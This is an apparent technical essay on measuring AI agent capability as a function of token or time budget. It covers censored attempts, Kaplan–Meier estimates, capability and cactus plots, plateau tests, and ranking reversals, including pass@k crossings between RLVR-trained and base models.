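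A censored attempt counts as a failure at any budget up to the one tested. It doesn't establish that the agent would fail with a larger budget or that it can't do the task. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested agents that search the medical literature, with a limit of 40 messages per attempt. In the harder version of the test, which hid the published review that answers each question, a further run with twice the limit showed that the agents' ranking depended on the budget.

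Both errors can also bias predictions. In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) predict an upper bound on the number of steps an agent will need for its next task, and adjust the bound as results come in. Treating every censored attempt as having exceeded its bound pushes later bounds too high, while ignoring censored attempts pushes them too low. They correct for this by randomly choosing which attempts to continue and weighting each result by one over the probability that its attempt was chosen.

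An evaluator could borrow the idea. Suppose 40 attempts remain unsolved at 10 million tokens, and there is only enough money to continue ten of them to 50 million. If the evaluator picks the ten at random and three succeed, the estimate is that twelve of the 40 would succeed by 50 million tokens. Picking the ten that look most promising would make this estimate too high.

### Attempts that stop at different points

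When every attempt has the same budget, the plain share of successes is all the tester needs. When some attempts stop earlier for outside reasons, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard tool in medical statistics, makes use of what they reveal up to that point. Let t₁, t₂, … be the costs at which successes occurred, dⱼ the number of successes at tⱼ, and nⱼ the number of attempts still running just before it. The estimated share solved by budget *t* is

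F(t) = 1 − ∏ (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ), with the product over all tⱼ ≤ t.

Suppose an outage had stopped A's attempts at tasks 7 and 8 after 1 million tokens. Five of the ten attempts had succeeded by then, leaving half the tasks unsolved. Three attempts were still running when A solved task 6 at 2 million tokens. One success among those three leaves an estimated two-thirds of that half, or one-third of all tasks, unsolved, so the estimated success rate is 67%. Counting the two interrupted attempts as failures would give 60%, and dropping them would give 75%.

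The method assumes that the attempts that stopped would otherwise have done about as well as those that continued. Random outages fit this assumption, but full context windows violate it because they mostly stop attempts that were already going slowly. The assumption also fails if the tester stops attempts because they look hopeless, which is a problem for any adaptive stopping rule.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies Kaplan–Meier curves to agents in episodes of up to 20 steps. The event is the agent's first "claim", which ends the episode, and agents that never make one are censored at step 20. Because the cutoff is the same for every episode, the curves match the simple share of episodes without a claim at each step. For capability curves, the Kaplan–Meier estimate becomes useful when budgets differ or runs break.

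An attempt in which the agent gives up should be counted as a failure, not treated as censored. Censoring it would assume that it was still as likely to succeed as attempts in which the agent kept working, and the estimate would come out too high. Such attempts are common in McFadyen and colleagues' log. With feedback on SWE-Bench Pro, 31.0% of attempts ended because the model kept repeating a wrong answer and only 0.3% because the budget ran out. On TerminalBench the figures were 21.0% and 13.2%.

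### Faults that look like failures

A crashed server, a broken marking script and an agent that can't do the task may all produce the same score of zero, so the log needs to record why each run stopped.

| Why the attempt stopped | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Correct submission | Success at that token count |
| Budget used up | Censored at the budget |
| Agent gave up, refused or repeated itself | Failure, including at larger budgets under the same protocol |
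| Context window full | Failure of this agent and scaffold, counted separately |
| Outage, crashed test environment or broken marking script | Rerun, or censored where the fault occurred |

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) drew 200 real requests made to a scientific agent and kept only the 178 that ran to completion under all nine models tested. Some models refuse some requests, so without this rule the averages would have covered different tasks. The rule also removes refusals from the scores. Dropping single attempts, such as those that filled the context window, would be less fair because it would favour the models that fill it most often. The team didn't retry failed runs.

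McFadyen and colleagues instead repeated any attempt in which a single model call exceeded 90 minutes. They also left out three of TerminalBench's 89 tasks because the marking script didn't reliably return a score. Repeating attempts after a timeout is fair if the server was stuck, but if the model was still reasoning, reruns replace slow attempts with quicker ones, so testers should publish the number of reruns. They should also look for faults in successful attempts as well as failed ones, because rerunning only the failures gives the agent extra chances.

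Faults do the most harm at large budgets. If an attempt has a 1% chance of being interrupted by a fault per million tokens, faults will interrupt about 1% of 1-million-token attempts but nearly 40% of 50-million-token attempts. Recording the interrupted attempts as failures would flatten the right-hand end of the curve, which would look just like a limit on the model's ability.

### Why the longest tasks hit the limit first

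Even with perfect servers, a fixed budget doesn't cut off tasks evenly. AISI compared how long tasks take skilled people with the fewest tokens that any tested agent had needed to solve them. The comparison covered 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks. In both sets the relation was roughly a power law,

c ≈ a·hᵇ,

where *c* is the least number of tokens, *h* is the human working time, *a* is a constant and *b* lies between about 0.7 and 1.0. With *b* = 1, a task ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. With *b* = 0.7, it needs about five times as many.

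AISI roughly estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. Taken literally, those figures rise faster than an exponent of 1.0 allows, so they are best read as loose orders of magnitude. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, is a firmer example. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

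Under a fixed budget, then, an agent can make a full attempt at short tasks but may run out of tokens on long ones before it could have succeeded. The power law can also be used to estimate how much a larger budget should help. A budget of *B* tokens covers tasks up to a length of (B/a)^(1/b), so raising it twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, should multiply that length by 20 to 70. But for one recent model in AISI's tests, the length of cyber task at which it succeeds 80% of the time rose only sixfold, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The power law describes the fewest tokens any agent needed to succeed, whereas a typical attempt also wastes tokens and fails for reasons that more tokens won't fix.

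Censoring may bias the fit. The plot omits tasks that no agent solved within the budget, so the long tasks that do appear are those that happened to need little compute. The true relation would then be steeper than the fitted one. AISI also warns that tasks vary widely around the trend and that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. It has so far tested the relation only in software and cyber work.

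### How many attempts, and on how many tasks

McFadyen and colleagues made five attempts per task in each condition and counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two succeeded, to rule out lucky one-offs. With so few attempts, an agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail all five about a third of the time and pass the two-success rule only about a quarter of the time. COCO's guidance includes a similar warning that four successes in 15 runs don't differ significantly from none in 15.

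More attempts per task help less than one might expect, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. If pᵢ is the chance of solving task *i* within the budget, the variance of the average score over *n* tasks with *k* attempts each is

Var(pᵢ)/n + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(nk).

Repeats shrink only the second term. Suppose an agent solves half of a benchmark's 100 tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. With one attempt per task, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points. Five attempts per task reduce it to 4.2, while the same 500 attempts spread over 500 different tasks would reduce it to 2.2. Repeats help more when we only want to know about these particular tasks, such as whether a model can reliably carry out one dangerous procedure. The first term then drops out, and five attempts per task cut the standard error from 3.0 points to 1.3.

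Bootstrapping gives an error band for the whole curve. The tester draws *n* tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, includes all the attempts at each drawn task, and recomputes S(t). After about a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the values at each budget form the band. To describe uncertainty about a fixed set of tasks, the tester keeps every task and redraws only the attempts within each one.

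The tester should also redraw related tasks together. *EvidenceAgentBench* has 65 questions from 50 medical reviews, and Gumus redraws whole reviews because two questions from one review are likely to be easy or hard together. When comparing two models, the tester should use the same drawn tasks for both in each round, which removes the variation in task difficulty that the models share.

Comparing A and B task by task shows that ten tasks give little evidence about which model is better. At 50 million tokens, B solved nine tasks and A solved six, and the difference comes entirely from tasks 7, 8 and 9, which only B solved. If neither model had a real advantage, there would still be a one in four chance that all three of these tasks favoured the same model.

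## Drawing the capability curve and reading it

We can draw the capability curves of models A and B directly from the log of their costs to success. Each curve's height at budget t is S(t), which for pass-or-fail tasks is the empirical distribution function of the cost to success.

| Budget (million tokens) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
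| Model B | 0% | 10% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

A's curve rises steeply and then stays flat from 2 million tokens to the right edge of the plot. B's curve starts later, meets A's at 6 million and has its last step at 40 million, when B solves its ninth task.

### One plot under several names

Solver researchers draw this plot under so many names that it's worth checking the axes before reading one. Moré and Wild (2008), in *Benchmarking Derivative-Free Optimization Algorithms*, call it a data profile. They designed it for people whose optimizer has to run a slow simulation at every step, and who want to know which solver does best on a small budget. Its height at α is

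d(α) = the share of problems *p* with t(p)/(n(p) + 1) ≤ α,

where t(p) is the number of function evaluations the solver needs on problem *p* and n(p) is the number of variables in the problem. They divide by n(p) + 1 because larger problems usually need more evaluations. Without the division, this is the capability curve.

An AI tester could instead scale token counts by the time a human needs for each task, since AISI found that the minimum number of tokens a task needs rises roughly in proportion to that time. A week-long task would then no longer sit far to the right of a one-minute task. But readers could no longer look up what an AI can do with 10 million tokens, so the unscaled plot is the better default.

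Maher, Ralphs and Shinano (2021), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms*, call the unscaled version a cumulative profile. The SAT community more often uses the cactus plot, which *Learning Branching Heuristics for Propositional Model Counting* (2020) describes as its standard way of comparing solvers. *Comparison of SAT-based and ASP-based Algorithms for Inconsistency Measurement* (2023) describes a cactus plot as the time measurements ordered from low to high. Model B's plot would have points at heights 0.4, 0.6, 1, 2, 3, 6, 12, 20 and 40 above the numbers 1 to 9. Swapping the axes turns this back into the capability curve, but the reader also needs the total number of tasks to convert counts into shares.

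The better solver is lower and further right on a cactus plot, but higher and further left on a capability curve. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) uses the capability-curve layout to compare three decades of SAT solvers. The budget can also be a resource other than time. CRIL, a French computer science laboratory, publishes contest graphs with memory on the vertical axis and the number of instances solved on the horizontal.

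"Survival plot" is the name most likely to mislead. *Solving Flood-It Puzzles* (2026) uses it for a plot of the share of puzzles solved within each time budget. *SMT-Solving Induction Proofs of Inequalities* (2023) uses it for a cactus plot of the running total, where B's ninth point would be at 85 million tokens instead of 40 million. The survival function in *Too much information* (2022) is the share of runs still unsolved, so it is the capability curve upside down.

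The denominator also needs checking, because some reports exclude instances from it. *Improving Directions in Mixed Integer Bilevel Linear Optimization* (2025) leaves out instances that every method solved in under five seconds and, in most of its plots, instances that no method solved. Dropping task 10, which neither model solved, would raise the right-hand end of B's curve from 90% to 100% and A's from 60% to 67%.

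No version of the plot shows which tasks a system solved. At 6 million tokens, A and B have both solved 60% of the tasks. They solved the same six, but the curves would look the same if B had solved a different set of six. Hansen and colleagues therefore never combine problems with different numbers of variables in one curve, since a user knows that number beforehand and can use it to choose an optimizer. Separate curves for short and long tasks are useful for the same reason, because a user of AI agents often knows roughly how long a job would take a person.

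A sudden bend in a curve may come from the system rather than the tasks. One solver in the SAT Museum changes its search method after 2,500 seconds, then solves many more of the 2002 contest problems within a short time. An agent's curve could bend similarly where the scaffold starts summarising the conversation.

### Reading at a fixed budget and at a fixed score

A vertical line at 1 million tokens gives the fixed-budget reading, which is 50% for A and 30% for B. A horizontal line at 50% gives the fixed-target reading, which is 0.8 million tokens for A and 3 million for B, nearly four times as many.

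Hansen and colleagues argue that only the fixed-target reading supports a statement such as "five times faster". Their optimizers try to minimize a quantity, such as the error of a design. If one optimizer reaches half the error of another on the same budget, we can't tell how much better it is, because halving the error may be trivial on one function and nearly impossible on another. The number of evaluations, however, has a true zero and a constant unit. The number needed to reach a target also stays the same if someone rescales the error, say by taking its logarithm, as long as they rescale the target in the same way.

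This argument applies well to a single graded AI task. A medical answer that scores 0.6 isn't twice as good to a patient as one that scores 0.3. The argument is weaker for the share of tasks solved, which is a count with a true zero. If a benchmark resembles a firm's work, going from 30% to 60% means twice as many jobs done, which the firm can price.

Combining many tasks in one curve also weakens the case for the horizontal reading, because the number of tokens needed to reach 60% depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. Suppose the benchmark gained ten trivial tasks that both models solve with 10,000 tokens per task. The tokens needed to reach 60% would fall from 2 million to 0.2 million for A and from 6 million to 0.6 million for B. B would still need three times as many tokens as A, but its lead at 50 million tokens would shrink from 30 points to 15. The ratio stays the same because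 A needs a third to a quarter of B's tokens at every level up to 60%. If A needed far fewer tokens than B on some tasks and far more on others, the ratio would also depend on the mix of tasks.

Above 60%, we can't calculate an exact ratio. B reaches 70% at 12 million tokens and A doesn't reach it within 50 million, so A would need more than four times as many tokens as B, if it could reach 70% at all. Hansen and colleagues suggest running the weaker system for longer. They also allow comparing final scores, but only to rank the systems.

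The vertical reading fails at the other extreme, when the budget is large enough for both models to solve every problem. Both score 100%, although one may need only a tenth as many tokens as the other. The horizontal reading can still show this difference.

The horizontal reading is unreliable where a curve is flat. In the experiments of McFadyen and colleagues, the average HealthBench score rose by only 0.3 points between 16,000 and 10 million tokens. Moving the target score by a third of a point, or marking slightly more strictly, could therefore change the number of tokens apparently needed to reach it by a factor of several hundred. Claims about how many times less compute one model needs than another are worth making only where both curves are rising. Someone with a fixed budget can use the vertical reading to compare the models' scores at that budget.

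### Tasks with graded scores

To draw a curve from their quality targets, Hansen and colleagues count each target on each problem as a separate problem to solve. The same method works for graded tasks. If Vᵢ(t) is the best score that attempt *i* has reached by budget *t*, the curve becomes

F(t) = the share of all pairs of attempt *i* and target *z* with Vᵢ(t) ≥ z.

(The inequality is reversed in the original because optimizers minimise.) The attempt from the previous section scored 0.3 after 10,000 tokens and 0.5 after a million. With targets at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, it has reached one of the four by 100,000 tokens, but it would have reached none if the lowest target were left out.

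López-Ibáñez, Vermetten and colleagues (2024), in *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms*, remove the choice of targets by keeping every score level. Their function is

α(t, z) = the share of attempts with Vᵢ(t) ≥ z,

a surface over budget and score. Averaging α over a set of targets gives F(t) for those targets. With more and more evenly spaced targets between 0 and 1, the average approaches the area under α at that budget, and for a single attempt this area is simply Vᵢ(t). So for scores between 0 and 1, a tester who has no reason to favour particular targets can just plot the mean of the best scores so far.

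The choice of targets had a modest effect when López-Ibáñez and colleagues ranked 211 optimizers by the area under their curves. On problems with two variables, rankings based on five targets differed from the attainment-function ranking by an average of almost three places per optimizer. With COCO's usual 51 targets, the difference was about one place. Differences this small could change which of two close systems ranks higher, but they would rarely move a weak system to the top.

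The full surface also shows how much attempts differ. A mean score of 0.5 can mean that every attempt scored 0.5, or that half scored 0 and half scored 1. At each budget, the line where α = 0.5 gives the score that half of the attempts have reached, and the line where α = 1 gives the score that all of them have reached, which would probably matter more to a hospital.

Some tasks have no known best score, such as making a program run as fast as possible. Moré and Wild set the target relative to the best result that any tested solver found:

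target = best + τ(start − best).

If a program takes 100 seconds at the start and the best agent gets it down to 20, then τ = 0.1 sets the target at 28 seconds, which requires 90% of the best improvement. At least one system always reaches such a target. But if a later agent gets the program down to 10 seconds, the target becomes 19, and the earlier agent now fails. Moré and Wild point out that a solver's data profile doesn't depend on the other solvers, but this is true only once the best value is fixed. An AI benchmark that uses relative targets should publish the reference value and keep it the same between releases.

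Maher and colleagues add a second panel to the cumulative profile to cover runs that hit the time limit. The left panel shows the share of instances solved by each time, and the right panel shows the share that finished within each distance of a proven optimum. The lines meet where the panels join because a solved instance has a distance of zero. A benchmark that gives partial credit could use the same layout to show how far failed attempts got.

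### The logarithmic axis

On a linear axis running to 50 million tokens, all of A's successes would fall in the leftmost 4% of the plot. Testers therefore usually use a logarithmic horizontal axis, where equal distances represent equal factors. On this axis, B's curve looks like A's shifted right by a factor of three to four, up to 60%.

Ord warns in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that this axis makes progress look cheaper than it is. A straight line on it means

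s = a + b·log₁₀ t, and therefore t = 10^((s − a)/b),

where *s* is the score, *t* the budget and *b* the number of points gained per tenfold increase. Each further point multiplies the cost by the same factor, so the cost rises exponentially. With *b* = 20, a system that scores 40% for $1 per task needs $10 to score 60% and $100 to score 80%.

Ord adds that a straight line is no evidence of clever reasoning. Researchers who simply ran a model many times and kept the best answer also got lines that looked straight between about 20% and 80%. Because scores stop at 100%, a wide enough plot shows an S-shape. Moving the curve to the left makes the system cheaper by a constant factor, but Ord is more impressed by a steeper slope or a higher plateau. He also asks developers to test old and new models over overlapping ranges of cost. OpenAI's early chart of o1 and o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles lacked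 this overlap.

His point about cost is correct, but exponential cost doesn't necessarily mean the agent is wasting effort. Suppose a benchmark has tasks that take a person 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 minutes, and the agent's tokens rise in proportion to the human time. Each tenfold increase in the budget then adds one task, so the steps follow a straight line on the logarithmic axis. A person's wages for the same tasks would rise just as fast. AISI thinks this pattern helps explain why benchmark curves keep rising smoothly as budgets grow. Adding a human curve to the plot, as Ord also recommends, would show whether the agent's costs grow faster than a person's.

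### Testing for a plateau

To judge whether a curve is still rising at the largest budget, McFadyen and colleagues measure its slope over the last doubling:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

where *y* is the score in percentage points and "cap" is the largest budget. Dividing by log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.30, converts the gain to points per tenfold increase. They call anything below 1 point weak growth.

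Model A solved 60% of tasks at both 25 and 50 million tokens, so its slope is 0. Model B went from 80% to 90%, a slope of 33 percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. But B's slope depends entirely on task 9, which it solved at 40 million tokens. If that task had taken 60 million, B's slope would also have been 0.

Real benchmarks have the same problem on a smaller scale. Each model made 500 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro in each feedback condition, so one late success raises the slope by 0.7 percentage points per tenfold increase in budget, and two are enough to pass the threshold. This may be why the results look so erratic, with Claude Opus 4.5 still rising only without feedback and Opus 4.6 only with it. On FrontierMath, with 60 attempts, a single late success raises the slope by 5.5 points. Bootstrapping the slope along with the curve would show how uncertain the slope is.

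The other benchmarks gave clearer results. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and so were all ten models that AISI had tested on its hacking tasks. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while those of the later models mostly kept rising. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only Opus 4.6 was still improving at 5 million tokens.

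Without feedback, every attempt on HealthBench ended when the model kept repeating its answer, so the early plateau is weak evidence of what the models could do if made to keep working.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues also compared performance at each benchmark's usual published budget with performance at the largest budget they tested. The gains below are averages over the six models and both feedback conditions, with the spread across models after the ±. The last column shows each gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets, which is the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

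| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest tested | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

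The spread in gains across models on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam is almost as large as the average gain, so some models gained far more than others. The usual budgets for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench are unclear because the paper gives them as output tokens in some places and total tokens in others.

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks have little headroom beyond their usual budgets. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro, where nearly doubling the budget raised the score by 0.3 points. TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points, but its budget grew by little more than a third, so its gain per tenfold increase in budget was almost as large as FrontierMath's. This estimate is rough because the budget increase was so small, but it agrees with the plateau test, which found that all six models' scores were still rising.

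AISI's summary of this research reports a larger gain than these, mainly because it starts from a smaller budget. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. Published budgets run from 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and from 0.5 to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro, and McFadyen and colleagues measured from the top of each range. Most of the improvement lies inside the range, so a tester who stops near the bottom misses gains that the higher baseline already includes.

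The 25% is also probably a relative increase, although AISI doesn't specify. A similar figure for Humanity's Last Exam, about 22% up to 5 million tokens, can't be in percentage points, since the whole gain from 64,000 tokens was only 11.9 points, or 15.5 with feedback. Single attempts at TerminalBench averaged 65.7% at the full budget, so a relative gain of 25% would mean they started from about 53% and rose 13 points.

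### When more computation lowers the score

These curves can't fall even when actual performance gets worse with more compute. McFadyen and colleagues limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per model call because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam had peaked at that length in earlier results. They also cite work by Gema and colleagues and by Laban and colleagues in which longer attempts did worse.

On SWE-Bench Pro, scoring the last submission instead of the best made no difference because, unlike on HealthBench, models kept a correct answer once they had it.

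Extra hardware can slow solvers down too. Maher and colleagues found that a commercial solver took 0.01 seconds to solve a small packing problem on one processor core and 0.22 seconds on 32, because coordinating the cores took longer than solving the problem. A much simpler program sped up from 133 seconds to 13. A team of AI agents might similarly lose time to coordination on a task that one agent could finish quickly.

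A tester can show such losses by plotting a second curve that scores the answer the agent would give if stopped at each budget. Suppose an attempt finds the right answer at 0.5 million tokens and replaces it with a wrong one at 3 million. On the usual curve, the attempt counts as a success from 0.5 million onwards, but on the second it stops counting at 3 million. The gap between the curves shows how much a perfect method of choosing among the agent's answers would improve the score. A user who can't recognise the right answer gets the performance shown by the lower curve, and if that curve peaks at 2 million tokens, the user should stop there even with budget left.

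## Finding ranking reversals across budgets

Model A leads model B at budgets below 6 million tokens, the two tie from 6 million to 12 million, and B leads from 12 million on. This change in which system leads is called a ranking reversal. Reversals can also come from the choice of summary measure or of systems to compare, but this one comes from the budget alone, and the two curves cross on the plot.

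### When one curve dominates another

One system dominates another when its capability curve is never lower than the other's and is higher at some budget. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance, and it makes the dominating system the better choice for a very wide range of users. Let *u*(*t*) be the value to a user, on a scale from 0 to 1, of a solution that takes *t* compute. The only assumptions are that *u* never increases with *t* and that a failure is worth 0. For example, *u* drops from 1 to 0 at the limit for a user with a hard limit, and slopes down for a user who pays by the token.

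Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, use integration by parts to write a system's average worth in terms of its curve:

U_A = ∫ S_A(t) dμ(t), where μ(t) = 1 − u(t).

Here dμ(t) is the worth that a solution loses as its cost passes *t*. The difference between two systems is therefore

U_A − U_B = ∫ [S_A(t) − S_B(t)] dμ(t).

The weights dμ(t) can't be negative, so if A's curve is never lower than B's, no such user prefers B, though a user may be indifferent if all the weight falls where the curves are equal. Conversely, if B's curve is higher at even one budget, a user with a hard limit at that budget prefers B. So when the curves cross, some users would prefer A and others would prefer B.

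The weights can also represent uncertainty about the limit. Someone who thinks the limit is equally likely to be 1 million or 20 million tokens expects A to solve (50 + 60)/2 = 55% of the tasks and B to solve (30 + 80)/2 = 55%. If they think the larger limit is more likely, they expect B to solve more tasks than A.

*Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2022) justifies averaging u, rather than using the worst case for example, with axioms about how a person chooses between runtime distributions. These distributions include mixtures, such as the runtimes of a solver that flips a coin to decide which program to run. One axiom requires that some mixture of the best and the worst of three distributions be exactly as good as the middle one. A user who refuses any chance of a timeout, however small, would reject this axiom.

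For AI agents, I expect the assumption about failures to matter more in practice, since a failed attempt still costs money. An agent that quits hopeless tasks early can be better for a paying user than one that has a slightly higher curve but spends its whole budget on every failure.

### The 2023 SAT Competition under other time limits

Graham and colleagues applied this to the 42 solvers of the 2023 SAT Competition. The contest ranked them by PAR-2 (failures count as twice the limit), with its usual limit of 5,000 seconds per instance. The winner, SBVA-CaDiCaL, dominates only the solvers ranked 8th and 16th. It nearly dominates some others. For example, the 21st-ranked solver is ahead of it only below about 10 seconds, and fewer than 10% of all successful runs finished that quickly.

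Graham and colleagues then recomputed PAR-2 for other limits. The winner stays first for limits above about 1,000 seconds. Below that, the fourth-ranked solver leads, except in a narrow range around 1,000 seconds where the third-ranked solver is slightly ahead. PAR-2 puts half its weight on the share solved at the limit and spreads the other half evenly over the shares solved at shorter times. So if the winner starts behind and overtakes only once, the curves of share solved against time must cross somewhat before 1,000 seconds.

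The rest of the ranking changes too. Cutting the time limit from 5,000 to 4,000 seconds moves solvers by an average of 0.7 places. Cutting it to 1,000 seconds moves them by 4, and cutting it to 10 seconds moves them by 12. In two random orderings of 42 solvers, each solver's position would differ by about 14 places on average.

To help a user who doesn't know the time limit in advance, Graham and colleagues plot each solver's regret, which is the best solver's utility at a given limit minus that solver's own utility. The fourth-ranked solver has zero regret at most short limits and only a little at long ones, while the winner's regret can be fairly large at short limits. Someone who may get 100 seconds or 5,000 therefore risks less with the fourth-ranked solver, and someone sure of getting more than 1,000 is better off with the winner.

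Neither model A nor model B is such a safe choice. Both have a maximum regret of 30 percentage points in share of tasks solved, B at 0.8 million tokens and A at 40 million. If the user knows that the budget will be at least 1 million tokens, B is the safer choice because its maximum regret falls to 20 points.

### A reversal that disappears in dollars

Suppose that A costs $15 per million tokens and B costs $3. The same log then gives these costs to success:

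| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $1.50 | $3.00 | $4.50 | $7.50 | $12 | $30 | >$750 | >$750 | >$750 | >$750 |
| Model B | $1.20 | $1.80 | $3.00 | $6.00 | $9 | $18 | $36 | $60 | $120 | >$150 |

B is now cheaper on every task that either model solved, so its curve dominates and the ranking no longer reverses. B used three to four times as many tokens as A on the six tasks that both solved, so it dominates whenever A's price per token is at least four times B's. If A's price were less than three times B's, A would keep its early lead, and between three and four times the curves would cross more than once.

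The equal token limits also translate into unequal spending limits of $750 for A and $150 for B. This doesn't undermine the comparison here because B is ahead even with the smaller limit. If A had led at $500, the tester would have needed to run B longer before comparing them.

### People against agents, and models before and after training

METR's RE-Bench reported an early AI example of a ranking reversal in 2024. It compared AI agents with 61 human experts on seven open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over separate attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The budget at which the experts overtook the agents is no guide to current agents, because it was measured with 2024 models.

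A more disputed crossing concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The budget here is *k*, the number of independent attempts at a problem. If *p* is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt,

pass@k = average over problems of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RLVR-trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. In the standard setting, each answer could be up to 16,384 tokens long. The trained models scored higher at *k* = 1, but the base models overtook them as *k* rose to the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at *k* = 128.

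Lucky guesses could explain this result, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 questions and for 23 of the trained model's 25. They conclude that RLVR makes a model more reliable at what it could already do but narrows the range of problems it can solve. But a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions scored higher than its base model at every *k*.

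Several replies dispute the conclusion about ability. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first narrows the range of solvable problems, then can widen it again if it goes on long enough.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) provides the most direct evidence, following individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model couldn't solve in 256 attempts became solvable, while others stopped being solvable, and the losses increasingly offset the gains. When training used only problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning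 Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a little help from a teacher model on problems at the edge of a model's ability improves pass@256 more consistently than plain RLVR.

A crossing doesn't show that training taught the model nothing, because the trained model can solve fewer problems in total and still solve some that the base model doesn't. But it matters for choosing a model, since someone who can easily check answers and run hundreds of attempts may do better with the base model.

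### Telling a crossing from noise

All of this assumes that the curves really cross. Error bars drawn separately at each budget can't establish this, because a crossing requires both that one system is ahead at some budget and that it is behind at a larger one. Neighbouring points on a curve also reuse the same attempts, so fifty consecutive points where one system trails may be little more evidence than one.

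Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, works with the difference between the two curves on the same problems, D(k), and draws a band around all of it at once:

D(k) ± c·σ(k),

where σ(k) is the standard error at *k*. To find *c*, Yang gives each problem one random weight, uses that weight at every *k*, and records the largest standardised deviation anywhere on the curve. After 4,000 rounds, *c* is the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. The data support a crossing if the whole band is above zero at some budget and below zero at a larger one.

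Yang retested four of the trained models from Yue and colleagues' study on a different pool of 1,000 problems, with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer. All four curves visibly crossed those of their base models, at *k* between 25 and 74. Only one crossing passed the test, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for the number of pairs tested. The failed tests aren't evidence against a crossing, since all four differences were in the same direction and the test often misses small differences.

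The limit on each answer mattered a great deal. The table shows the trained model's lead over its base model in percentage points. The first three rows use the pool of 1,000 problems, and the last four use 1,060 new competition problems.

| Trained model and token limit | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at largest k | Crossing supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, 8,000 | +19.1 | +0.5 (k = 64) | No |
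| DeepScaleR-1.5B, 16,000 | +8.3 | −1.1 (k = 256) | No |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, 32,000 | +7.6 | −1.5 (k = 64) | Yes |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, 32,000 | +7.6 | −2.0 (k = 128) | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B, 32,000 | +11.4 | −2.1 (k = 128) | Yes |
| AceReason-7B, 32,000 | +5.3 | +0.8 (k = 128) | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B, 32,000 | +3.7 | −0.1 (k = 128) | No |

An 8,000-token limit cut off 30.6% of the base model's answers but only 12.2% of DeepScaleR's. Answers cut off before their conclusion count as wrong, so the tight limit hid the base model's strength at large *k*. The base model's answers are also longer, so it uses more compute than DeepScaleR at the same *k*. If the results were plotted against total tokens, the base model would get fewer attempts for the same budget and would probably overtake DeepScaleR later.

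Where the crossing is real, Yang traces it to a small minority of problems. The shared base model solved two problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL's training, the model solved one 105 times and never solved the other. There are about 2–3% of problems that a base model could solve but the trained model does not, because it repeats the same wrong answer. This hardly affects pass@1. But in a set of 100 problems, each problem lost this way lowers the trained model's pass@*k* by one percentage point relative to the base model's, once *k* is large enough for the base model to solve it.

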